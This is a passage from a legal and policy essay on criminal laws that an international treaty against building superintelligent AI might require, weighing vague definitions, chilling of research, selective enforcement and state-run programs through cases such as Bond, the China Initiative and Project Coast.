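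Research by AI agents raises a similar question about when guilt begins. An agent asked to fix slow code might find a training method that needs a tenth of the computation. A researcher who then reads the agent's report hasn't done prohibited research, but he may start doing it if he understands the result and tells the agent to continue.

### Copying the treaty, or having no offence at all

Legislators might try to avoid these choices by copying the treaty's words into their criminal code. The United States did much the same with chemical weapons, which led to *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, learned that her husband had made her close friend pregnant. Over several months, she spread two irritant chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend noticed them nearly every time and suffered only a minor burn on her thumb.

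Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and she received six years in prison. The implementing law followed the treaty in defining a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that, read literally, the law would cover a parent who thought of killing the family's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar. All nine justices voted to overturn her conviction. Six held that Congress hadn't clearly meant to cover such a local crime. The other three thought the statute plainly did cover it, and would have overturned the conviction on constitutional grounds.

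The definition of AI in MIRI's draft could cause the same trouble. It describes AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, and Scher and colleagues admit that this may be too broad because it could cover a spellchecker. That hardly matters for the training limits, which no spellchecker would approach, but it matters a great deal if a legislature combines the definition with the website's restriction on all AI research outside machine learning. Someone who invented a better spellchecker from hand-written rules could then technically be a criminal. Courts might overturn her conviction, as they did Bond's, but Bond's case took seven years.

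Without a specific offence, prosecutors may have to rely on a different one, as they did in a Chinese gene-editing case. In November 2018, the biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Chinese guidelines prohibited this, but the criminal code didn't mention it. Prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally because he had no medical licence. In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. It also convicted two of his colleagues.

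He Jiankui was convicted of practising medicine without a licence, so a licensed doctor who had run the same experiment might have had a good defence. China closed this gap with an amendment that took effect in March 2021. It made implanting a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal a crime if the circumstances are serious. The maximum sentence, for the worst cases, is seven years in prison.

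A government without an AI offence could similarly charge developers with fraud, export violations or breaking the terms of a licence. The analogy with the new Chinese offence is weaker, because implanting an embryo is a single physical act that nobody could perform unknowingly. A large training run is the closest equivalent in AI, but working out a better algorithm involves no comparable act.

### Lies and hidden chips

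Making it a crime to file a false declaration avoids nearly all of these difficulties. In the earlier example, the researcher declared 3 × 10²³ operations for a run of 3 × 10²⁴. The prosecutor has to prove the true figure, the declared figure and that the researcher knew they differed. American law already provides for up to five years in prison for knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to the federal government. It might not cover a lie told directly to the treaty body's inspectors, who wouldn't be American officials, in which case Congress would have to extend it.

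MIRI's draft calls for an estimate of a training run's size before the run begins, and an honest estimate can turn out 20% too low. The offence should therefore cover giving an estimate that the person didn't believe, or failing to correct one after learning it was wrong.

Concealing chips is nearly as easy to define. Scher and colleagues would give states 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, with serial numbers where they exist, and require them to update the register at least every 90 days. Owners couldn't move AI chips without 14 days' notice and the treaty body's approval, and they couldn't rotate chips between sites to defeat monitoring. An inspector can count chips and compare the total with the register.

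The law would still have to state what to measure. Article II of *If Anyone Builds It* measures a cluster only by its speed, while Scher and colleagues also include any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Ten of Nvidia's H200 chips are about as fast as ten H100s but hold 1,410 gigabytes, so their owner would have to register them under Scher and colleagues' text but not under Article II. The owner could find the memory figure in the product specification.

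These offences don't cover a company that tells the truth. If the executive declared a run of 3 × 10²⁴ and went ahead, only the ban on training could make her a criminal. The other members would at least learn from her declaration what she was doing before she had finished.

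## Would such laws chill legitimate research or be enforced selectively?

Researchers who can't tell where a criminal ban begins may give up lawful work, an effect that lawyers call chilling. Prosecutors can't charge every offender, so they may choose defendants because of their nationality, their politics or their lack of powerful friends. Better definitions help reduce chilling, but they do much less to prevent selective enforcement.

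### Why cautious people stop early

Suppose a university researcher has an idea that might make AI training cheaper. She would accept at most a week in prison in exchange for publishing it, and a conviction would bring five years, or about 260 weeks. She would drop the idea if she thought her chance of conviction was above one in 260. She alone would serve the sentence, even though other people might gain a hundred times as much from the paper as she would.

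An executive set on building ASI might accept an expected sentence of four years, as in the earlier example. The same law therefore deters the researcher much more readily than the executive, whom the treaty's supporters worry about most.

An unclear limit makes this worse. MIRI's draft restricts methods that "dramatically" cut computation. Suppose the researcher thinks a court might set the limit anywhere between a 20% cut and a 60% cut, with every point equally likely. Even if she expects only one violation in twenty to end in a conviction, she can't safely aim for a cut of more than about 23%. If the court would have set the limit at 50%, she has given up legal research on cuts between 23% and 50%. Her university's lawyers may be even more cautious, because they would be blamed for an arrest but get no credit for the paper.

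Supporters of a treaty can reply that they want people to stay well away from prohibited work. A method that halved the compute needed for training would weaken every compute threshold in the treaty, and it could not be withdrawn once public. If prohibited development risks a catastrophe, losing some papers may be acceptable. This argument is good for efficiency research but poor for work that makes AI safer or helps inspectors catch violations. Such work often uses the same techniques as efficiency research.

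### The AI work most exposed

A numerical limit on training would not affect most university work. A researcher who trains an existing model with 70 billion parameters on another billion tokens uses about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, which is less than 1/200 of the 10²³ that MIRI's draft allows for further training. A student who trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens uses about 1/20,000 of that limit. A small mistake in the calculation would not put either of them over it.

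The restrictions on research are more worrying for AI safety researchers. Some deliberately train a model to deceive its users so they can check whether their methods detect the deception. Others try to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities, since a test that underestimates those abilities makes the model seem safer than it is. A prosecutor could describe either project as advancing AI capabilities. And a researcher who finds out why a model fails at some task may also learn how to improve it.

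Efficiency research is most at risk from such laws because its normal purpose is so close to what the treaty would ban. But the same research also lets a hospital run a diagnostic model on a cheap computer. Researchers who publish their code face a different risk, because they can't control what a stranger in another country does with it, and MIRI's research controls extend to publishing and teaching.

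Universities are badly placed to manage this legal risk. A large AI company can ask a team of lawyers whether an experiment is legal and pay for the defence if the lawyers are wrong. A doctoral student may have nobody to ask except a supervisor who is equally unsure. If her co-author works abroad, they also have to consider two countries' versions of the offence.

### German scientists and their foreign colleagues

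German stem cell researchers faced that last problem for years. Producing human embryonic stem cells had been illegal in Germany since 1991. In 2000, Oliver Brüstle asked the German Research Foundation (DFG), Germany's main funder of university science, to support a project that needed imported cells. His application started a national argument, which Taupitz describes in *The German Stem Cell Act*. The Act of 28 June 2002 allowed licensed imports, but only of cell lines created before 1 January 2002. Importing or using cells without approval was punishable by up to three years in prison.

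The threat to collaboration came from an ordinary rule about accomplices in the German criminal code. A person in Germany who helps with an act abroad can be guilty even if the act is legal where it happens. A scientist in Bonn who emailed advice on a new cell line to a colleague in London might therefore have committed a crime, although the colleague had not. Stafford's *Stem cell collaboration illegal* reports that government officials and legal experts confirmed this risk. Moving abroad didn't always remove it. The Scientist's *DFG seeks to clarify stem cell rules* reported a warning to researchers who still held German professorships, presumably because German law also covers some acts that public officials commit abroad, and many professors are civil servants.

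The DFG commissioned an opinion from a Bonn law firm and a Max Planck institute for criminal law to clear up the confusion. The lawyers confirmed that working with colleagues abroad who were producing embryonic stem cells would be illegal. Stafford's *Germany drafts stem cell plan* reports that, two years later, the research ministry was still preparing legal guidelines for scientists who wanted foreign partners but feared breaking criminal law.

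The DFG then asked parliament to remove the threat of criminal sanctions for Germans who worked with foreign partners or in foreign laboratories. It also asked for access to newer cell lines. It did not ask to change the older ban on embryo research because, its spokeswoman told BioWorld, "nobody wants to open that box again". On 11 April 2008, the Bundestag moved the cut-off date to 1 May 2007 and limited the offence to cells in Germany. Germany was therefore able to keep its ban while dropping most of the liability for helping colleagues abroad.

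It is hard to say how much research Germany lost. Stafford reported in *Stem cells trickle into Germany* that officials had approved only five import applications about a year after the Act took effect. Some people took this as a sign that leading scientists were going elsewhere, but the small size of the field and the need for each application to pass an ethics committee could also explain the low number. Reports from those years describe legal warnings rather than trials, so the fear apparently didn't depend on anyone going to prison.

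AI research would probably be more exposed to such a rule than stem cell research. The Bundestag could easily narrow the stem cell offence because cells have a physical location. Two people working on an algorithm in a shared document may not know in which country their work legally takes place.

### When the test is the crime

Security researchers look for weaknesses in computer systems so that the owners can fix them. To an outsider, this work can look just like a break-in, and researchers have complained for decades that computer-crime laws treat it as one.

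The UN Convention against Cybercrime requires each party to make intentional access to a computer system "without right" a crime. About 73 countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, and it needs 40 ratifications to enter into force, according to Digital Watch's *UN cybercrime treaty signed in Hanoi amid rights concerns*. Experts told governments that the ban on unauthorized access could cover good-faith research that finds dangerous flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reports. A group representing more than 160 technology companies, including Meta and Dell, gave a similar warning and stayed away from the signing (The Jakarta Post's *More than 60 UN members sign cybercrime treaty opposed by rights groups*, 2025).

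The convention allows a country to limit the offence to people with dishonest intent but doesn't require it to. One member could therefore imprison a researcher for work that is legal in another, and both would be complying. A separate article on hacking tools exempts authorized testing, but that doesn't help someone who notices a flaw in a website she had no permission to test. In epicenter.works' *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime*, rights groups object more broadly that the text does too little to protect security researchers, whistleblowers and journalists.

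These are predictions, mostly from organizations that wanted a different treaty. The extra harm may be small in countries that already punish unauthorized access. Just Security notes that 32 of the countries that signed in Hanoi also belong to the older Budapest Convention, and that the new treaty builds on that convention's framework. Some evidence suggests that fear of the law affects security research in general. In a 2016 survey organized by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, 60% of researchers said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a company to disclose a flaw, though the question covered lawsuits as well as prosecutions.

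In 2016, a group of American academics wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test for racial discrimination. Breaking a site's terms of service might have been a federal crime, so they sued the government to settle whether the research was legal before they did it. The government replied that it had no plans to prosecute them. In 2020, nearly four years after they sued, a judge ruled that their plan wouldn't break the law. The Justice Department adopted a policy in 2022 against charging good-faith security researchers, though a later attorney general could withdraw it.

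The clearest example from AI is in Britain, where making an indecent image of a child is a crime even if a computer generates it. To check whether its image model would produce such a picture, a company would have to ask for one, and it might commit the offence if its safeguards failed. In the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), ministers acknowledged that criminal liability meant "developers can't carry out safety testing on AI models". A government policy paper added that developers therefore couldn't tell when their safeguards had failed.

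The law did cover these developers' test, unlike in the German case, where developers overestimated a vague risk. An AI treaty could also cover the work of a safety researcher who has to create a dangerous ability to measure it.

Parliament responded by creating a new crime and a way to exempt testers. Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool intended for creating child abuse images. If a company commits the offence, a director or manager who consented to it or connived at it is also guilty, which is a much more demanding standard for liability than the one in *Park*. The offence was not yet in force in the version of the Act dated 25 August 2026.

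The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", because it targets people who optimize models to produce abuse images. The section's wording mostly supports this, since a general image model isn't made for that use. But anyone who possesses or supplies such a tool without realizing it must prove that they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect. The approach would also be difficult to copy for ASI, because a faster training method has many innocent uses, whereas there is almost no innocent reason to train a model on abuse images.

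Testers aren't automatically exempt either. Since 29 June 2026, a minister has had the power to create a defence for people the government authorizes to test AI tools, but the minister must first make regulations. These can set fees and make it a crime to break the conditions of authorization. Ministers mentioned AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as likely testers. An independent academic without authorization would have no more legal protection than before.

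### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to stop the theft of American technology for China. It is probably the best recent example of what scientists fear from selective enforcement. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases by December 2021. Of the 148 people charged, 130 (88%) were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had pleaded guilty or been found guilty.

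The first figure doesn't prove bias, because a programme to catch people spying for China will focus on people with links to China, many of whom have Chinese ancestry. The cases against academics are more troubling. Investigators looked into at least 150 scientists and prosecutors charged about two dozen, according to the South China Morning Post. Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome* puts the number of cases at more than 20 and reports that most ended in acquittals or hung juries. That is slightly imprecise, since prosecutors dropped several before trial, but the government's record was certainly poor.

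Prosecutors charged many of the academics with leaving information off forms, not with stealing secrets. They accused Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, of hiding a post at a Beijing university while he received NASA funding. An FBI agent admitted at the trial that he had used false information to put Hu on the no-fly list. The jury couldn't agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu, who had lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022, after officials at the Department of Energy said its forms hadn't required him to disclose the links in question. In 2024, an appeals court threw out Franklin Tao's last remaining conviction, almost five years after the Kansas chemist's arrest.

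Prosecutors did win some of the initiative's cases. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who isn't of Chinese descent, of lying about his paid work for a Chinese university and of tax offences. But the cases that failed are a reason to doubt that a false-declaration offence would solve the problems with defining AI crimes. The offence was clear enough for judges to see when prosecutors hadn't proved it, but investigators could still choose whose forms to check.

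The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. The official in charge said he had found no decision based on bias, but accepted that the programme had created the impression that the government treated people of Chinese origin as disloyal.

Xie, Lin and colleagues, in *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), tried to measure the effect on scientists by tracking the institutions listed on more than 200 million papers. A scientist whose listed institution changed from an American one to a Chinese one, for example, counted as having left. According to a summary by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, departures of China-born scientists rose by 75% after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China.

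They also surveyed scientists of Chinese descent in the United States and received 1,304 replies.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Find it harder to recruit top international students than five years earlier | 86% |
| Feel unsafe | 72% |
| Have considered leaving the United States | 61% |
| Avoid applying for federal grants | 45% |
| Feel unwelcome | Over a third |

The figures on leaving and grants come from the Stanford summary, and the rest come from *In the aftermath of 'The China Initiative'* (2023). A separate survey by the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organization, found that 42% of Chinese scientists thought the initiative would affect whether they stayed (AsAmNews' *Researching while Chinese American should not cast suspicion*, 2021).

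The prosecutions probably don't explain all of this. Departures were already rising before 2018, and the same years brought a pandemic, attacks on Asian Americans, stricter visa rules and generous job offers from Chinese universities. The people most worried about investigations may also have been the most likely to answer a survey about them. The figure for federal grants is the most useful, because applying for a grant means filling in the forms that had led to other people's arrests. It suggests that some scientists avoided federal money to protect themselves from government scrutiny.

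The same could happen under an AI treaty. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 came from China, slightly more than came from the United States. If American prosecutors treated AI violations as a Chinese threat, they would frighten the largest national group among these researchers. Some would presumably move to China, which might not enforce the treaty as strictly. Even impartial prosecutors would charge many people of Chinese origin, and would struggle to convince other researchers from China that they were not choosing defendants by origin.

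### Small developers and national champions

Prosecutors can also favour the powerful. After the 2008 financial crisis, the only American bank to face criminal charges over its mortgages was Abacus, a family business in New York's Chinatown. A jury acquitted it in 2015. In 2012, the giant bank HSBC admitted failing to stop money laundering by drug cartels, paid about $1.9 billion and avoided a trial. A few months later, the attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks had become so large that prosecuting them without hurting the economy was difficult, though he later took this back.

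Prosecutors had reason to be careful. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its conviction in 2002, and about 28,000 Americans lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later.

The same problem would arise with AI companies. A government might hesitate to charge a company whose models its army uses and whose shares make up much of the stock market. The "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders–Casar bill could make it more reluctant, because a conviction would close the company. A prosecutor who wanted to look tough could instead charge a start-up with 12 employees. The start-up would also be more likely to have made mistakes in its declarations, because it couldn't afford a compliance department.

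A government could also use those mistakes against its critics. Nearly every company that files hundreds of forms a year gets something wrong. Officials who disliked a chief executive's speeches could have her company's chip register checked line by line while leaving a friendlier competitor alone, and every charge they brought might be accurate.

### Prosecutions across borders

In December 2018, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at Vancouver airport. The United States wanted to try her for misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Days later, President Trump said he might intervene in the case if it helped him get a trade deal with China. By then, China had detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. All three went home in September 2021, after Meng reached an agreement with American prosecutors.

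The charges against Meng may have been well founded, since she accepted that she had made untrue statements to the bank. But once a president had treated the case as a bargaining chip, few people in China would believe it was about bank fraud. An AI treaty with an extradite-or-prosecute duty would lead to more arrests like hers, and the suspects would work in an industry that both governments consider vital to national security.

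The cybercrime convention's critics expect similar abuses. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on the UNCC ahead of the Signing Ceremony* argues that the convention will help governments prosecute human rights defenders beyond their borders and harass employees of technology companies. The convention requires members to gather and share electronic evidence about any "serious crime", which means any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. If a country set a five-year maximum for prohibited AI research, it could use that rule to request a foreign researcher's emails.

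Members can refuse a request if they have good reason to think its purpose is to punish someone for their race or political opinions. Just Security also points out that democracies kept a long list of speech crimes out of the convention, although countries can negotiate a protocol with more offences from 2027. A government determined to harass foreign AI researchers could do some of this without a treaty, but a treaty would let it claim it was only meeting its obligations.

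### What would remain without prison terms?

California's SB 1047 shows how much of the opposition to an AI law might remain if nobody could go to prison. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required safety precautions for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. The state senate passed it by 32 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). At that point, the bill would have required a senior officer of each company to certify every year that the company had complied, under penalty of perjury, which can bring up to four years in prison in California.

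Opponents in the start-up world warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how others would misuse their software. Wiener denied this, and he was largely right, since perjury normally requires a statement that the speaker knows is false. But California law also treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker doesn't know to be true as equivalent to a knowing lie. An honest belief is a defence, but an officer who had to certify a safety programme she hadn't checked herself still had some reason to be nervous.

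Wiener removed the clause in August 2024. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* said that the bill created no new criminal liability and that false statements would bring only civil penalties, as Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported. The amendments also changed the legal standard for developers, and some people thought they weakened the bill (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

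Many opponents weren't satisfied, and most of their hostility was evidently to liability of any kind. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* welcomed the end of criminal liability but objected that the fines could still bankrupt an individual or a small company. It quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's argument that the bill would hurt open-source development by making developers liable for what others did with their models. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, mainly because it regulated models by size and cost rather than by how people used them.

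Under an AI treaty, some losses to research would likewise come from the ban itself. Safety researchers would have no new frontier models to study, whether the penalty for training one was ten years in prison or a large fine. Nobody could openly publish a banned method. Laboratories doing controlled research would have to report to monitors, and some would decide the research wasn't worth the trouble.

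Criminal penalties add the possibility of arrest at an airport and months of detention before trial. The risks are worst for researchers who aren't citizens of the country they work in, because a conviction may also get them deported. Accomplice rules like Germany's can extend these risks to someone who only answered a colleague's question. Fines and licence conditions could still discourage foreign collaboration, but a university could pay the fine or apply for the licence for the researcher.

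Selective enforcement depends less on the threat of prison. During the Justice Department's China Initiative, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, wrote to universities about scientists it suspected of hiding foreign ties. Science magazine reported in 2023 that the agency had raised concerns about 246 scientists, most of them Asian, and that 103 had lost their jobs. The inquiries were administrative, and the universities conducted them mostly in private.

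A criminal defendant at least gets a lawyer, a public trial and a prosecutor who must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt. Hu got his job back after a judge examined the evidence against him. Few of the 103 scientists who lost their jobs after the health agency's inquiries had the chance to have a judge examine the evidence against them.

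## What could such laws do about a program run by the state itself?

Suppose the defence minister orders the oversized training run. The executive's company supplies the staff, and the army supplies the data centre. A secret decree exempts the project from the criminal ban, and officials leave the building off the chip register. The minister's colleagues control the prosecutors, so if the researcher tells a foreign inspector the true size of the run, he may be the only person who goes to prison.

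A *state-directed program* is prohibited development that a government orders, funds or knowingly shelters. Critics of a duty to criminalize such work can argue that it fails against these programs, which rival governments probably fear most. It may even help them. If a ban closes private projects, anyone who still wants to build ASI has to work for the state. A government could also let researchers facing charges choose between prison and a secret laboratory. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that in the 1930s the secret police arrested microbiologists to obtain their expertise cheaply and forced some of them to work as prisoners, in one case on a vaccine for the Red Army.

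### The Soviet biological weapons program

When the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, it was starting a massive expansion of its own program, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Its scientists would use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organization that looked like a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. The cover was partly true, because about half the staff at its roughly 40 facilities worked on cures and antidotes while the rest worked on new weapons, according to the Federation's *Biopreparat*.

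The treaty made the program more secret without making it smaller. Zilinskas writes that the program was classified even more highly than the nuclear program because it was about to become illegal. Few people on the General Staff knew of it, and even Biopreparat's managers weren't cleared to know about the top-level decisions. Such secrecy could also protect people from prosecution later. If 30 teams each handled a thirtieth of a 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP run, each would see only 10²³ operations, and most of the staff could truthfully say they didn't know the total was illegal.

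The full extent of the program emerged only after two of its senior scientists defected, as Chas (2022) recounts. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, 17 years after the convention entered into force. Russian officials later went back to claiming the program had been defensive, and no one is known to have stood trial for running it.

The convention had no inspectors and no explicit duty to criminalize, so this history doesn't test such a duty directly. But a criminal statute would probably have added little, since the people who ran the program were far more powerful than any prosecutor. A statute might have mattered slightly more at the program's start. Zilinskas argues that Soviet biologists, whose field had fallen behind the West's, promoted the military uses of genetic engineering to get state support. In a country with independent courts, the risk of prison might discourage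 a scientist from proposing such a program to the army.

### Vil Mirzayanov's arrest

Russia prosecuted a chemist who revealed secret weapons work. Vil Mirzayanov had headed the counterintelligence department of a Moscow institute that developed nerve agents. In 1992, he co-wrote a newspaper article about a new, highly potent nerve agent. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the work had continued until at least that spring, while Moscow was assuring other governments that it had stopped making such weapons.

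Mirzayanov's own institute asked the Security Ministry to consider charging him. *Landmark Court Case Won by Mirzayanov* (The Moscow Times) reports that the institute's representative said it was following a secret instruction. Officers arrested him on 22 October 1992 for disclosing state secrets and held him for 12 days. When his closed trial began in January 1994, he refused to attend and went back to jail for about a month. *Mirzayanov Vil Sultanovich* (Iofe Center) reports that the prosecutor general dropped the case that March because he found no crime in what Mirzayanov had done. By then the US government and human rights groups had protested, according to *Chemical Arms Whistle-Blower Cleared* (Los Angeles Times, 1994). Mirzayanov later won damages, but a court overturned the award.

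The Chemical Weapons Convention did not open for signature until January 1993, so the institute's scientists hadn't broken it when Mirzayanov wrote his article. Russia has since passed the kind of law that a treaty duty to criminalize would require. Article 355 of its criminal code, in force since 1997, punishes the production of banned chemical weapons with five to ten years in prison. But after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Russia's foreign ministry repeatedly said that Novichok didn't exist. Proekt points out that the state had nonetheless tried Mirzayanov for disclosing information about it. A government that denies the weapon exists is unlikely to prosecute the people who made it under Article 355.

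### Wouter Basson's trial

A new government may be more willing to prosecute than the one that ran the program. Wouter Basson, a military doctor, ran Project Coast, the apartheid government's secret chemical and biological weapons program, although South Africa had ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975. He went on trial in October 1999, five years after apartheid ended, on 67 counts that included murder, conspiracy, fraud and drug offences. *S v Basson* (2005), a judgment of the Constitutional Court of South Africa, notes that the case did not examine whether the weapons program itself was lawful. Basson said the program was purely defensive.

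Prosecutors therefore had to connect Basson to particular deaths and payments. They alleged that he had supplied poisons to kill prisoners in Namibia, whose bodies soldiers dropped into the sea from aircraft, and that he had arranged for a refugee camp's water to be contaminated with cholera bacteria. Before Basson entered a plea, Judge Willie Hartzenberg threw out six conspiracy counts because the planned crimes would have taken place abroad. The judge also excluded the record of Basson's bail hearings, where prosecutors had used answers he had been forced to give in an earlier fraud inquiry.

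The trial lasted 30 months and heard more than 150 witnesses. Many had taken part in apartheid operations and had received or expected immunity, so the defence could say they were shifting the blame. Daily Maverick's *How Mbeki’s NPA failed to hold Wouter Basson accountable* (2026) also faults the government for giving prosecutors too few lawyers. In April 2002, Hartzenberg acquitted Basson on the remaining counts, which the Mail & Guardian put at 46.

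An appeal court ruled against the prosecutors in 2003. In September 2005, the Constitutional Court of South Africa rejected their claims that Hartzenberg had been biased and should have admitted the bail record, but it reinstated the six conspiracy charges. It found that the alleged plots had a "real and substantial link" to South Africa because members of its military had planned them there. The prosecutors still decided not to retry the defendant because, according to the International Crimes Database, the trial court had already rejected the evidence behind those charges.

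A law against developing biological weapons would have made the prosecutors' job much easier. They would have had to prove only that Basson knowingly ran a program to develop such weapons, not who had poisoned whom, though he could still have claimed the program was defensive. Because of the rule against retroactive punishment, the law would have had to exist before he started, which is a good reason to require such laws early, while governments still intend to comply. But in South Africa the apartheid parliament would have had to pass the law, and it could have exempted the army.

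Outgoing rulers can also protect the people who served them from prosecution. In February 1990, six weeks before Namibia became independent, its South African administrator granted South African soldiers an amnesty. South Africa's Constitutional Court held that the amnesty didn't prevent prosecutions in South Africa. An amnesty for an AI program might likewise fail to protect its staff from prosecution in other countries.

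A change of government doesn't guarantee that anyone will pursue these cases either. A former prosecutor told a commission of inquiry in August 2026 that political interference, lack of will and limited resources had held back apartheid-era prosecutions, according to SABC News' *TRC Cases Inquiry hears lack of political will hindered prosecutions* (2026). Former president Thabo Mbeki, who took office in 1999, denied any interference and blamed the prosecuting authority, as Mail & Guardian's *Eugene ‘Prime Evil’ de Kock testifies at Khampepe Commission* (2026) reports.

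Basson could still lose his medical licence. Daily Maverick's *Dr Delay* (2026) reports that the council regulating doctors opened an inquiry in 2007, and that a judge refused to stop its case against him in 2026. He was then 75 and still seeing patients.

### Refusing an order

If the law covers state programs, a researcher can refuse a minister's order to start a training run on legal grounds, whatever the researcher's politics. He can say that the run is a crime and ask for written proof that it isn't, though the government may well have that proof ready.

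The UN Convention against Torture requires states to make torture a crime, and American law punishes torture abroad with up to 20 years in prison. After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA used waterboarding and other harsh methods on prisoners. Justice Department lawyers advised in memos that these methods weren't torture. When a new administration reviewed the program in 2009, the attorney general said he wouldn't prosecute anyone who had followed that advice in good faith, and no CIA officer stood trial for using the approved methods.

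The torture law at least made officials nervous enough to seek legal cover, and the public later learned from the memos what the government had approved. An AI law could create a similar record, but it would be less useful in a country where nobody could force the government to release it.

Companies have more freedom to refuse than soldiers do. After the 2001 attacks, the US National Security Agency asked telephone companies for customers' records without court orders. Qwest, one of the large ones, refused because its chief executive thought the request was illegal, according to his lawyer. Other companies were said to have helped, and in 2008 Congress removed much of the legal risk for companies that had assisted by protecting them from the lawsuits against them.

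### Arrest abroad and official immunity

A state may never charge the researchers who work on its own program, but they might travel to a country that would. Whether that country can try them depends partly on official immunity, the rule that one state's courts generally don't judge another state's officials.

| Person | Protection from foreign criminal courts |
|---|---|
| Serving president, prime minister or foreign minister | Complete while in office, even for private acts |
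| Other officials, and former leaders | For official acts, with disputed exceptions for the gravest crimes |
| Employee of a private contractor | Usually none, though she may claim to have acted for the state |

In 2002, the International Court of Justice ruled that Belgium had violated international law by issuing an arrest warrant for Congo's serving foreign minister, even though the charges included crimes against humanity. A second kind of immunity lasts after a person leaves office, because it protects the state's acts rather than the person. A defence minister who ordered a training run would have a strong claim to it.

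A treaty can weaken an official's claim to immunity. British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, in London in 1998 at Spain's request. Britain's highest court held that he had no immunity for torture committed after the torture convention bound all three countries. The convention defines torture as something that officials do or allow, so immunity would have left almost nobody to prosecute. Britain still let Pinochet go home in 2000 because the government considered him too ill for trial. Prosecutors could make the same argument under an AI treaty that expressly covered officials, but they might not be able to under one that only required states to punish "persons".

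In 2022, the International Law Commission proposed six exceptions to the immunity for official acts: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, apartheid, torture and enforced disappearance. The list doesn't include making biological weapons or building dangerous AI.

Even without immunity, states rarely catch the foreign agents they charge. Britain has charged three men it says are Russian military intelligence officers over the Salisbury attack, partly under its chemical weapons law, but Russia doesn't extradite its citizens. In 2009, an Italian court convicted 23 Americans, nearly all CIA staff, in their absence for kidnapping a cleric in Milan. None served their sentence in an Italian prison, though Portugal detained one and nearly sent her to Italy. Such charges make foreign travel risky, but a government can warn its staff to stay at home.

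### Companies that work for the state

Many AI projects are partly private and partly governmental. In July 2025, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A month earlier, the US Army had made four technology executives, including senior figures at Meta and OpenAI, reserve officers. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organizations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work.

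It may be hard to tell whether the state or a company ordered the prohibited training. A company might start an oversized training run and tell the military later, or a ministry might order one under a contract for "logistics software". A criminal law that exempted anyone working for the state would give every developer a reason to get a defence contract. Without that exemption, a contractor would still risk prosecution after the next election.

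Contractors are also easier to pressure from abroad than officials. They have foreign customers, investors and data centres, and courts may not treat them as part of the state. In 2021, an American appeals court refused to give the Israeli spyware company NSO Group immunity from a lawsuit, although NSO said it had acted for foreign governments. That was a civil case, but the ruling would probably worry an executive facing criminal charges abroad. If she couldn't safely visit London or Tokyo, her company might turn down the secret contract. A ministry that employed its own researchers and owned its own chips would have much less to lose.

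### An international crime?

Some crimes can be prosecuted even if no national parliament has passed a law against them. In 2025, a Johannesburg court allowed prosecutors to try two former policemen for crimes against humanity over an attack on young activists in 1982. South Africa had no statute on such crimes at the time. But Daily Maverick's *Understanding the landmark court ruling on apartheid-era crimes* (2025) explains that customary international law, which comes from what states consistently do and accept as law, is automatically part of South African law unless it conflicts with the constitution. The judge also held that there is no time limit on prosecuting these crimes.

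In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest a crime against humanity that would apply to a researcher who seeks to develop ASI "at the expense of the people of Earth". A government couldn't avoid such a rule by failing to pass a law. However, crimes against humanity currently require a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and a training run is not such an attack. The proposed wording would also not cover most developers, who say they are trying to benefit humanity.

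The political philosopher Catriona McKinnon proposed a broader crime in 2017, which she called postericide. People would commit it by intentionally or recklessly engaging in systematic conduct capable of bringing humanity close to extinction. Her main concern was climate change, but the idea fits AI fairly well, since a developer who expected great benefits could still be reckless.

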